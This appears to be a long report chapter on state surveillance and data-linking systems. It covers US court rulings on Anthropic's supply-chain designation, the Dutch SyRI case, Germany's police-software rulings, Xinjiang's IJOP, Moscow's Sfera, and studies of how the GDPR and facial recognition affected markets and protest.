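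| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against this designation | Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

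The California court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the designation before it resulted instead from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. It cited evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. It held that the government didn't have to show malicious intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on that point. The majority also found that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the statute required before an exclusion, but considered the error harmless.

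By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its models after the Pentagon had installed them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates to it. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling. Both cases concerned the designations, so neither settled whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse purchased data on Americans.

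The D.C. Circuit's reasoning bears on whether AI systems themselves can limit what rulers do. Governments once needed police officers and clerks who might refuse an order, and a model trained to refuse mass surveillance could provide a similar check. Under this ruling, the government may exclude a supplier because of such refusals, at least from military contracts, and look for another with fewer objections.

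A supplier's refusal is also an uncertain privacy protection, because the company can change its policy and the people the policy protects have no right to enforce it. If only a few companies can build the best models, letting them decide which government work to permit gives them considerable power too. A statute restricting the purchase and analysis of bulk data would bind every supplier and agency, and Congress would be accountable for it.

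### What the law delayed and what it left open

Officials built the new SAVE in 58 days, and the courts took another 396 days to rule against it. The ruling then restrained the agencies for 95 days, or for less if the League was right that they did not fully comply. If the government wins the appeal, the privacy laws will have only interrupted the data merger.

The Privacy Act may have been more effective in the five decades before 2025, when agencies kept Social Security and immigration records largely apart long after computers could have joined them easily. The Act's share of the credit is uncertain, because earlier governments may not have wanted a national citizenship check. But staff at DHS knew in 2025 that the new system didn't comply, which suggests that the rules still shaped what officials regarded as normal, even though they didn't stop a project that the president had ordered.

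The 90-day rule, an election law, probably protected more voters in the autumn of 2026 than any privacy law did. It limits what officials may do with a result however they obtained the data, so a rule like this can still work after agencies have merged their files. Voters can also see whether officials have broken it by checking their own registration. By contrast, the federal workers could not see who had opened their records, and learned the details only through a lawsuit.

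None of these rulings restricts what the government may learn about the population from data it holds lawfully or buys. The government also did not openly refuse to obey the courts in these cases. When Sooknanan set aside the new SAVE, the administration asked higher courts for permission to resume it. If the administration had kept using it anyway, the privacy laws would have posed no technical obstacle, because the two agencies had already connected their databases.

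## Government decision systems compared: the Netherlands, Germany, China and Russia

In the American cases, officials who lost in court asked higher courts for permission to continue. Elsewhere, some governments have given up a system after losing a case, some have rewritten the law, and some face no court that could rule against them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares AI systems under several of these governments.

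### Six systems under six governments

Sania and colleagues chose systems with credible evidence that they used AI and enough public information in English. Each had to be a tool for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, and the systems together had to cover different kinds of political regime.

| System | Where | What it is for | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock | United States | Tracking cars by their number plates | Expanding |
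| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Spotting suspects in public places | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | Dropped by the city |
| Lavender | Gaza | Recommending people as targets to the Israeli military | Reportedly no longer in use |
| IJOP | Xinjiang, China | Finding people the police consider a threat | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Taking metro fares by face recognition | Expanding |

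Sania and colleagues collected audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots, press investigations and other records, mostly in July and August 2025. They described each system at ten stages, from the first proposal through testing and launch to its present state. They also noted every feature that helped produce one of six traits of authoritarian rule: greater power to coerce, weaker accountability, safeguards that exist only on paper, control of information, punishment in advance, and exclusion of particular groups.

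Lavender, the Israeli military's targeting system, is an example of safeguards that exist on paper but are weak in practice. The military said that analysts verified each target, but investigative reporters found that analysts spent about 20 seconds checking that the person was male.

Sania and colleagues had expected these features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but they found no clear pattern by regime. For example, officials in the United States, Britain, China and Russia had all linked many sources of data. Some similarity was to be expected, because every system in the study was of a kind that earlier researchers had associated with authoritarian use. They also looked only for features that help authoritarian rule, and left the features that restrain it for later work. They have good evidence that democracies build systems with some of the same features as those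 in autocracies, but they did not measure whether these features do as much harm in democracies.

Only Amsterdam formally dismantled its system, SlimmeCheck. In tests, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others and performed worse than the city's existing method. The American and British systems kept growing, like the Chinese and Russian ones.

### Flock, Sfera and the meaning of "centralised"

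Sania and colleagues define a system as more centralised the more the executive controls or influences it and the more data sources it connects. They rated IJOP and Sfera the most centralised and Flock the most fragmented. They gave no scores, so this ranking is a judgement.

Moscow introduced Sfera as a modern way to pay for the metro. It draws on passport records, public services and local administration, and the limits in Russia's 2022 law on biometric data do not apply to the police or intelligence services. By 2022, police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also said police had arrested them shortly before major holidays, when they had no protest planned. Taking the metro to work could therefore lead to a past protester's arrest.

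Flock Safety is a private company whose number-plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities. Its customers, who include businesses and homeowners' associations, own the data their cameras collect. The network counts as fragmented because no single authority runs all of it.

Sania and colleagues argue that this fragmentation carries risks of its own. The company can't detect misuse by its customers, and private customers get no legal training. Police have to record a reason for each search, but the reasons are often too vague for an auditor to check. Informal sharing also lets federal agencies obtain data that state laws were meant to keep from them. If one town takes down its cameras, those belonging to other customers keep running.

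The study's definition combines ownership and data, but one can be centralised without the other. Flock's cameras have many owners, yet police can search data across the network, which also connects to the FBI's national crime database. A shared search tool gives each camera's owner fewer chances to refuse a request.

### SyRI and the right to private life

Dutch officials used water records to investigate people's households long before they had AI. In a project called Waterproof, which began in 2005, they compared welfare claimants' water use with their registered living arrangements in 65 municipalities. This was a real case of the earlier example, in which a benefits office predicts who has a lodger. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators moved such matching into a separate environment they called the "black box". Its successor, SyRI ("system risk indication"),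 had its own legal basis from 2014.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI worked:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the minister for social affairs to run a project, usually in one neighbourhood.
2. They supplied records from as many as 17 categories, including work, tax, housing, property and fines.
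3. An agency replaced people's names with codes and linked the files.
4. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, such as a bank balance that had grown very fast. Less probable signs earned more points.
5. Analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the decoded files of people who scored above a threshold. If they still saw a risk, they issued a "risk report", which the police could also request.

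The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a report about them existed. They could find out about a report only by asking to see the register.

Several civil-rights groups sued, and a trade union joined them. The government refused to show even the judges its risk model, because people who knew the warning signs could change their behaviour to avoid them. The economic work on misreporting suggests that this difficulty is real. The judges accepted that welfare fraud was serious, that the law stated its purposes clearly enough, and that SyRI was not then using self-learning software. The law already contained several standard privacy protections, including coded names, a duty of confidentiality and deadlines for deleting data.

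The court still ruled that SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that officials could not have put into the system. Each agency decided whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began. Officials had used SyRI only in districts they regarded as problem areas. The judges could not see the model, so they could not tell whether it treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud.

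The SyRI judgment of 5 February 2020 was limited in scope. The judges removed the legal basis for SyRI but kept a neighbouring section that lets the same agencies exchange data to fight fraud. They did not order the government to publish the risk models or delete everything SyRI had collected, nor did they forbid risk scoring in general. They suggested that other legal safeguards might make up for a model being secret.

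The government complied. In April 2020 the responsible minister, Tamara van Ark, wrote to the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament, that she would not appeal and would not consider new requests to use SyRI. She said she was not appealing partly because SyRI had not proved its worth against fraud. The government was hardly using SyRI by then, as no project was running and nobody had requested one for some time.

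No single system replaced SyRI. The agencies kept their power to exchange data, and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later reported in *The Algorithm Addiction* that SyRI had resurfaced despite the ban. Parliament meanwhile passed a wider law on data sharing, which took effect on 1 March 2025. The Government of the Netherlands' *Senate approves Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) explains that the law covers four existing partnerships, which deal with matters such as domestic violence and organised crime. SyRI's welfare-fraud teams are not among them.

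Some of the groups that had fought SyRI also opposed this law. In a May 2020 letter to the cabinet, *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (Platform Burgerrechten, 2020), they wrote that SyRI had failed because it lacked proper limits and effective safeguards against abuse. According to the trade magazine Computable, critics call the new law the "Big Brother law", but it requires the partnerships to notify people when exchanging their data. That corrects one of SyRI's worst faults, and people who are notified can at least ask a lawyer about it.

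### Germany's two rulings

German judges had set limits on linked records much earlier. In 1983 the government planned a census that would also have let officials use the answers to correct local population registers. Many people threatened a boycott, and some challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. On 15 December the court allowed a census in principle but struck down the parts that combined statistical and administrative uses of the answers. It reasoned that people who can't tell what the authorities know about them may stop using their rights, for example by staying away from a meeting.

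The court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of dignity and personality. Under this right, people may in principle decide who uses their data and how. A law can restrict the right, but it must state the purpose for which the data will be used, and officials must keep to that purpose. This requirement is the origin of purpose limitation in German constitutional law. The government held the census in 1987, under a new statute.

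Forty years later the court applied these ideas to software that searches many police databases at once. The police in Hesse were using such a platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year. The American company Palantir supplied it, according to Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023). The GFF, a civil-rights organisation, and several other groups brought the complaint against Hesse's law. Hamburg had a similar law but had never used it.

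The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) treats such analysis as two separate intrusions, one of which is the reuse of old data. Police may reuse data for a new purpose only if that purpose is about as important as the one that justified collecting the data. For instance, they could not search recordings from a murder inquiry for evidence of shoplifting.

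The other intrusion is the new knowledge that the software produces. By combining records and making assumptions about a person's connections, it can come close to a full profile, even if officers obtained every record lawfully. The court therefore held that purpose limitation might not be enough, and set stricter conditions for analyses that could reveal more.

| What the analysis can reveal | What the police need |
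|---|---|
| Detailed new information about people | Specific signs of a danger to life, liberty or something equally weighty |
| Less intrusive information | Specific signs of a danger to something of considerable weight, or weaker signs if more is at stake |
| Only what officers could realistically have found by hand, or only which places are dangerous | Purpose limitation may be enough |

Both state laws failed because they let the police analyse unlimited data by any method merely as a precaution against future crimes. The states pointed out that software for unlimited analysis did not yet exist, but the judges answered that they had to assess what the law allowed, regardless of current software. The ruling is therefore more durable than one tied to a particular product, since a better AI model gives the police no new authority.

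The ruling protects individuals much more than it limits what the state can learn about everyone. A map of dangerous streets may need no justification beyond purpose limitation, although residents would notice the extra patrols. The court also examined only the power to prevent crimes, because the complaint about a parallel power to avert dangers was inadmissible.

Hamburg's provision became void at once. Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023, but only where the police already suspected a particularly serious crime and expected similar ones that would endanger lives or the state. Officers had to explain each use in writing and leave out data from phone taps, undercover agents and similar sources. Hesse passed a revised law that summer.

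Other states used the ruling as a guide to building a lawful system, so the court's conditions have shaped their laws but have not stopped the software from spreading. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reported that, on the day the court announced the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister said he would prepare a legal basis for his state's system. Bavaria passed that law in 2024, and the GFF challenged it in July 2025. Baden-Württemberg authorised similar software in November 2025, after its police had already signed a contract with Palantir.

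### IJOP in Xinjiang

Most of the public evidence about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) comes from leaked documents and from a copy of the phone app officials use with it. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a German security company reverse-engineered a version of the app from November 2017. The researchers could not log in, so they learned much less about the central system than about what the app required officials to do.

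IJOP collects data on everyone in Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. It tracks the location of phones, identity cards and vehicles. It also receives information from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, officials who visit people at home, and petrol stations, where drivers have to swipe their identity cards. It links all this data to each person's national identity number.

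The system flags people who use more electricity than normal, stay abroad "too long" or leave their registered area without permission. It also flags people driving someone else's car and relatives of anyone who recently got a new phone number. The app marks 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs that hide a user's browsing. An officer receives an "investigative mission", questions the person or their family, fills in a form and decides whether the police should investigate further.

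Little of this requires advanced AI. The cameras use AI to recognise faces, but Human Rights Watch found that much of the rest seemed to consist of simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate". The officials who set the rules and carry out the detentions hold the power in this system.

The best evidence of the consequences is the Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), a confidential paper from June 2017 that leaked two years later. In one week, IJOP sent local officials in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds of the people on the list were detained. The Chinese government called the leaked documents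 "pure fabrication and fake news", according to the ICIJ, the network of journalists that published them.

The officials could not detain another 5,508 people for the time being. The bulletin mentions people who had moved away, phones registered under false names and borrowed identity papers. Gaps in the data evidently slowed the authorities, but the officials in charge responded by calling anyone who was hard to check a "risk within risks" and ordering a more thorough search.

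Attempts to avoid surveillance could have the same effect. A woman in Xinjiang, frightened after a policeman questioned her about her phone number, bought a new SIM card with her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained them both for buying the card and using it to call her daughter abroad. Encryption and false names can protect people when many others use them for ordinary reasons, but where hardly anyone dares to, using them helps the police decide whom to question.

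Officials could not safely refuse either. The app scored them on how well they completed their tasks, which made it harder for them to quietly do less than they were told. Officials seen as disloyal were also detained in the Xinjiang campaign.

Nobody outside the Communist Party could stop the system. The police ministry answered only to the Party, which also controls the courts, and people had no formal way to see or challenge their IJOP file. Human Rights Watch concluded that many of the practices broke Chinese law. For example, police need a warrant to search a phone, but former residents described searches without one. Using WhatsApp was not a crime, either. China's general data protection law, passed later, in 2021, covers state bodies but excuses them from telling people about the use of their data if doing so would hinder official work.

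### Law, databases, courts and obedience

| | SyRI | German police software | IJOP | Sfera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A detailed statute | State police laws | Very little; many practices apparently illegal | A biometrics law that exempts the police |
| Separation of databases | Linked for one project at a time | Linked for police searches | Linked permanently | Linked to passport and city records |
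| Independent courts | Ended its legal basis | Set conditions | None | None in Russia able to stop it |
| Did officials obey? | Yes, though it reportedly resurfaced | Largely, by rewriting the laws | No court ruling to obey | Rejected the European court's authority |

Whether a system had a statute did little to distinguish the good cases from the bad. The Dutch system, SyRI, had a detailed statute and still violated the right to private life, while the police in Xinjiang ignored some of the laws that applied to them. None of the four governments kept its databases fully separate. The Netherlands came closest with SyRI, because officials linked files only for a particular project and had four weeks after the analysis to destroy the data of people who were not flagged.

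The courts made a larger difference, but in the Netherlands and Germany they relied on organisations with lawyers and money to bring cases, and on governments having published enough about their systems for someone to object. A court in Xinjiang would have heard few such cases even if its judges had been independent, because the authorities suppress the groups that might bring them.

Court rulings also protect privacy only if governments obey them. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Article 8, the same article a court in The Hague had used to end SyRI, by using facial recognition against a man who had protested peacefully on the Moscow metro. By then Russia had left the European Convention and had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments, so the ruling had no practical effect there.

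The four cases are consistent with the idea that independent courts keep a system like SyRI from turning into one like IJOP, but they can't prove it. The Netherlands and Germany differ from China and Russia in their courts, press, elections and civil society all at once, so the comparison can't show which of these matters most. The cause may also run the other way, because a government that intends to detain a minority has good reason to weaken its courts first. The systems also had different aims. SyRI was meant to recover money, and nobody knows what the Dutch government would have done if its judges had struck down a system it believed was preventing terrorist attacks.

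The choice of cases adds to the problem. Sania and colleagues could study only systems with a public record in English, so they would have missed any that a government had kept secret, in a democracy or elsewhere. They say that six cases don't support general conclusions.

Comparing each country before and after a ruling gives somewhat better evidence. The Dutch government promised to stop using SyRI within three months of the judgment, and Hesse rewrote its law by the court's deadline. But the Dutch had little use for SyRI, while the German police valued their software, and the German states changed the law and kept it. The US government wanted its expanded citizenship database, SAVE, enough to take the case to the Supreme Court, which let it continue for the time being. These three cases suggest that courts can most easily stop the systems that governments care about least. Statistical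 studies of surveillance in China can compare many more places, but the same Party governs all of them, so the studies can't show what an independent court would have changed.

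## Statistical studies of privacy law, market concentration and surveillance

Researchers can estimate how much a privacy law changed a market, or how much surveillance technology reduced protest, by comparing thousands of websites or hundreds of Chinese prefectures. But each study measures something much narrower than concentration of power.

### Websites before and after the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. An organisation that handles personal data must have a legal basis for doing so, such as consent, and must state its purpose in advance. Regulators can fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The law was partly meant to reduce the imbalance of power between people and the organisations that hold their data, so if it had strengthened the largest data companies, it would have worked against one of its own aims.

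Most websites rely on outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. These vendors often receive an identifier for each visitor. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites. An automated browser that appeared to be in France visited each home page just before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and 13 more times by early December.

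The study measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market with very many small firms. Here, a vendor's share is its share of all the links between websites and vendors. If a large vendor serves 50 websites and five small ones serve 10 each, the index is 50² + 5 × 10² = 3,000. If the large vendor then loses 5 websites and each small vendor loses 2, the index rises to about 3,250 even though every vendor has lost business, because the large vendor now has 53 per cent of the remaining links.

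Something similar happened in May 2018.

| | Just before | One week after | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Advertising vendors per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Concentration index, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Concentration index, advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Within a week, websites had cut the number of vendors they used by about 15 per cent, and market concentration had risen by 17 per cent. The share of websites using Facebook fell from half to 45 per cent, but Facebook's share of all links rose slightly. When Google and Facebook were excluded, the concentration index fell by 6 per cent. By December, the overall number of vendors per website and overall concentration had returned to their starting levels, but websites still used 6 per cent fewer advertising vendors, and concentration in advertising was still 6 per cent higher.

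The timing is the main evidence that the law caused the change. Johnson and colleagues had only one reading from before the deadline and no unaffected group for comparison, because American websites with European visitors often had to comply too. Still, about three-quarters of the fall came within two days of the deadline, and it is hard to think of anything else that would have made so many websites drop vendors at once. The December figures are much less certain, because vendor numbers had grown by about 6 per cent in the year before the law, so the apparent return to normal may hide a small lasting reduction.

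The percentages can also mislead because an index of 171 is far below 2,500, the level above which American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated. But that figure combines vendors that don't compete with one another. The separate indexes for visitor measurement and social media were already above 4,000 before the law, and they rose by another 4 to 6 per cent in the first week.

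### Why the largest firms gained

Compliance has large fixed costs, because a company needs legal advice, new software and trained staff however many customers it has. *Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025), a review that Amazon paid for, cites estimates of $550,000 in initial costs for a smaller company and an average of $15.8 million for the 500 largest American companies. The large companies paid about 29 times as much, but their revenue is often more than a thousand times as large.

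Consent rules help companies that people already deal with. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 review by Martin and von Grafenstein, describes a well-known company that had to ask its customers for consent again. The share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57 to 72 per cent, but only 4.7 per cent agreed to location tracking and 3.5 per cent to having their data shared with others. A new company with no customers of its own may depend on the kind of sharing that nearly everyone refused.

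In the first week, however, consent does not seem to have caused the rise in concentration. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by 20 per cent among websites that used software to ask for consent and by 17 per cent among the rest. The websites themselves were choosing the big vendors. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Site owners may have thought Google's product was better or legally safer. Concentration also rose by 19 per cent among vendors that probably used personal data and by less than 6 per cent among the others, so the largest companies ended up with a bigger share of the data that the law was meant to protect.

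Small websites seem to have lost visitors as well. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) found that less popular sites generally suffered more after the GDPR, especially in the first three to nine months, and that the difference remained after 18 months. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), which covers 5,790 websites, also found that small sites were vulnerable, but the effect did not shrink steadily as site size increased.

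Rules on passing data between companies therefore have less effect on a company that already collects most of what it needs. A rule against anyone making certain inferences would not favour such a company in this way, although large firms would still find it easier to pay for compliance.

### Doubts about the GDPR studies

*GDPR* (2025), a paper from CNIL, the French data protection regulator, makes the most thorough case for caution about studies of the GDPR's effects. Many studies compare European companies with foreign ones, but foreign companies often adopted European rules too, which makes the comparison unreliable. Researchers also struggle to separate the effects of the GDPR from those of decisions that Google or Apple made at about the same time. Most of the studies concern online advertising, which depends on personal data far more than manufacturing does. Hardly any studies have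 measured the benefits to the people whose data the law protects.

Critics can probably complain both that the law is expensive and that nobody enforces it, though CNIL says they can't. A cautious firm may spend heavily to obey rules that others ignore. Surveys of German companies are consistent with this. Six years after the law took effect, nearly 80 per cent had not fully implemented it, and about as many said it had made their work more complicated. CNIL accepts that large companies find the rules easier to meet.

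Other results are mixed. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found little change in the trackers inside Android apps in Britain, where the same few companies remained dominant. Qifan Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that the law reduced concentration among social media companies until 2020, after which the effect nearly disappeared. Yang studied the platforms people use, not the vendors behind other websites, so both results could be right.

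The newest reviews criticise some of the well-known studies more than the website results. One study blamed the GDPR for the disappearance of a third of the apps in Google's store around 2018, but Martin and von Grafenstein point out that Google was removing low-quality apps at the time and that Apple's store showed no such pattern. Another found that European firms stored 26 per cent less data in the cloud than they would have if they had kept pace with American firms. The gap was largest among manufacturers, which is unexpected for a law about personal data, and America's AI boom may explain much of the difference. The reviewers nevertheless conclude that the law has hurt innovation. On tracking, *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) agrees that, although websites cut their trackers, the structure of the industry hardly changed and may have become more concentrated.

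Reviews differ even on the results of a single study. Decarolis and Firullo cite a study by Frey and Presidente as showing that exposed firms lost 8 per cent of their profits and 2 per cent of their sales. CNIL cites the same study as showing that technology firms lost 2.1 per cent of their profits and none of their sales. The figures may come from different versions of the study or different groups of firms, but each review uses the one that suits its case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that the costs of privacy get more attention than the benefits because companies can see the costs in their accounts and lobby against them, whereas the benefits appear in nobody's accounts.

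Overall, there is strong evidence that concentration rose briefly, and reasonable evidence of a small lasting rise in advertising. Little of this evidence is directly about AI. The closest is a study of voice assistants that Martin and von Grafenstein describe. It found that after California restricted the trade in personal data, companies with large stores of their own data invested more and pleased their customers more than their competitors did. But Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that power over AI also comes from chips, cloud services and control of the channels that reach users. Privacy law could not remove those advantages, and making it more lenient would not have prevented them.

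Concentration among companies can also make it easier for a government to collect information about everyone, because officials have fewer companies to approach when two or three hold most of it.

### Protest and facial recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether AI helps an authoritarian government stay in control, and whether that government in turn helps the AI industry. They counted 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats that news media reported in China between 2014 and 2020, and matched these to local governments' contracts with facial-recognition companies.

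Unrest led security agencies to buy more facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture, an area roughly between a county and a province, rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), its agencies bought 0.20 standard deviations more in the next quarter. Before the unrest rose, they had bought only slightly more than usual.

Some other change, such as rapid growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, the researchers used the weather, because thunder or heavy rain on a day when people elsewhere in China are protesting helps to predict local unrest but presumably doesn't directly affect what the police buy. When they counted only the unrest that these conditions predicted, the estimate rose to about 0.38. That figure depends on how a computer randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 divisions was 0.24, so the lower estimates seem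 safer.

Finding out whether the technology worked was harder, because the places that bought it were the ones with the most trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at how strongly each prefecture reacted to weather that usually goes with unrest. In simplified form, they found

effect of such weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

where A is the number of standard deviations by which the prefecture's accumulated security AI exceeds the average. An average prefecture has an effect of 0.92, and one that is a standard deviation above average has an effect of 0.69, a quarter less. Prefectures that had also bought many high-resolution cameras saw the effect fall by half or more. Cameras on their own made no clear difference, which suggests that people feared identification more than they feared being on film.

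The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The weather is random, but local governments chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought more may have become better at repression in other ways. This is less likely because AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies had no clear effect on unrest, and allowing for police hiring hardly changed the result. Police who are better at preventing protests may also be better at preventing news about them. The researchers respond that China has generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that they found similar patterns for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest.

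A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. With fewer officers on the street, there are also fewer who might refuse a ruler's orders.

The data predate today's language models. More capable AI could follow conversations and plan investigations, not just match faces, so its effect on protest might well be larger. These data can't be used to estimate how much larger. Beraja and colleagues caution that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI.

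### What the suppliers gained

The companies benefited from the unrest. Beraja and colleagues followed each firm before and after its first security contract from a prefecture with above-average unrest. In the two years after the contract, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Many of these were commercial, such as systems for shops. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Political connections or good management probably don't explain these gains, because the firms had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts, and security contracts benefited them more than contracts with other public bodies in the same places.

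Data is part of the explanation. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared contracts from police forces that had many surveillance cameras with contracts from forces that had few. Firms that gained access to more video later wrote more commercial software, even compared with firms that won other government contracts in similar areas. This comparison separates the value of the data from that of the money fairly well. A firm can train a program on police footage of a whole city, which no shop could have collected, and later sell software based on that training.

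Purpose limitation would interrupt this exchange if a government obeyed it, because the police did not collect the footage to help a company build products for shops. The rule would have to cover the trained model as well as the footage. Today's language models learn mostly from text, much of it public, so police video probably gives their makers a smaller advantage. Tax, health and benefit records could be more valuable to a company that wanted to run a government's decisions.

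### The dictator's information problem

Surveillance may also make the information it collects less reliable. In the 1990s, the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma", in which the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can trust what they say. Timur Kuran, another economist, used the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real opinions in public, and argued that it helps explain why almost nobody foresaw the revolutions of 1989.

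Fear of arrest can make silence almost useless as evidence for a system that learns from people's posts. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 people in a hundred oppose the government. In a fairly free country, 80 per cent of opponents and 10 per cent of supporters post criticism online. Of the 69 people who post none, only 6 are opponents, or 9 per cent, so silence is good evidence of support. After a wave of arrests, only 5 per cent of opponents and no supporters dare to post criticism. The silent group now contains 28.5 opponents and 70 supporters on average, so 29 per cent of it opposes the government. That is almost the same share as in the whole population, so silence is now almost no evidence of support.

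In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, the political scientist Eddie Yang trained AI to make censorship decisions, using data from a real Chinese censorship programme, and found that more past censorship and repression made it less accurate. It did worst in political crises, when people suddenly said what they thought. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer countries helped. Because Yang could change the training data directly, the study is good evidence about the models, but it is weaker evidence about governments, which have other sources of information. The finding about data from freer countries has become more important, because current language models are trained on an enormous amount of uncensored writing from around the world.

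*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), by the political scientist Xu Xu, suggests that digital surveillance can largely overcome a dictator's ignorance of who the serious opponents are. Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Afterwards, the counties spent more on security, arrested more political activists and spent less on public services. Xu's explanation is that a government has to keep everyone reasonably content when it can't identify its serious opponents, but once it can, it arrests them and saves the money. Similarly, the seller in the earlier example charges everyone less when it can't tell buyers apart. The comparison shows that surveillance caused these changes only if the counties would otherwise have followed similar paths, and the ones that adopted it first may already have been changing.

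These findings conflict less than they appear to. A camera at a demonstration records who attended, regardless of what they have posted online. Predicting how many people would join the next demonstration requires some idea of what people believe, and frightened people can hide their beliefs much more easily than their movements, payments and phone calls. A repressive ruler with good AI might therefore suppress known activists very effectively but still badly misjudge public opinion.

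The ruler's ignorance does not automatically help the opposition either. People who hide their views from the government usually hide them from their neighbours too, so each may think she is almost alone. Privacy protection instead lets people speak honestly to one another without the government listening. A kinder ruler would also learn more if people could answer its questions anonymously, provided they believed their answers were anonymous.

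### Reading and searching after 2013

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activities because someone may be watching. The German Constitutional Court predicted this effect in 1983. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents about American surveillance of the internet. This let researchers test the prediction, because public knowledge of surveillance changed suddenly while the surveillance itself did not.

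In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from the start of 2012 to August 2014. After the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, visits fell by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the calculation, and the long-term trend turned from growth to decline. Less sensitive articles showed no comparable break. But the data can't show who stopped reading or why. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised visits just before the revelations.

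Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's published index of search volumes in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* and found a much smaller effect. They had people rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the American government. Across eleven countries, searches for the riskier terms fell by a few per cent relative to the others. Comparing terms within the same country and week removes general changes in internet use, so this design is stronger than a simple before-and-after count, but it still assumes that nothing else reduced interest in the riskier terms.

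Experiments can identify causes more directly. In *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of her 255 participants that the government might monitor their online activity, then asked whether they would discuss American air strikes on Islamic State. The reminder mainly reduced willingness to speak among people who thought surveillance was justified and believed most others disagreed with them about the strikes. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but people who say in a survey that they would stay quiet may not do so in practice.

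The best evidence that surveillance does lasting harm comes from East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, had few computers. For *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on either side of Stasi district borders. Some district offices recruited far more informers than others, for reasons that had little to do with the people living near the border. Long after reunification, people in counties that had had more informers trusted one another and public institutions less, and they earned less. Surveillance by AI needs fewer informers, so it might do less harm to trust between neighbours, but it could also reach many more people than the Stasi did.

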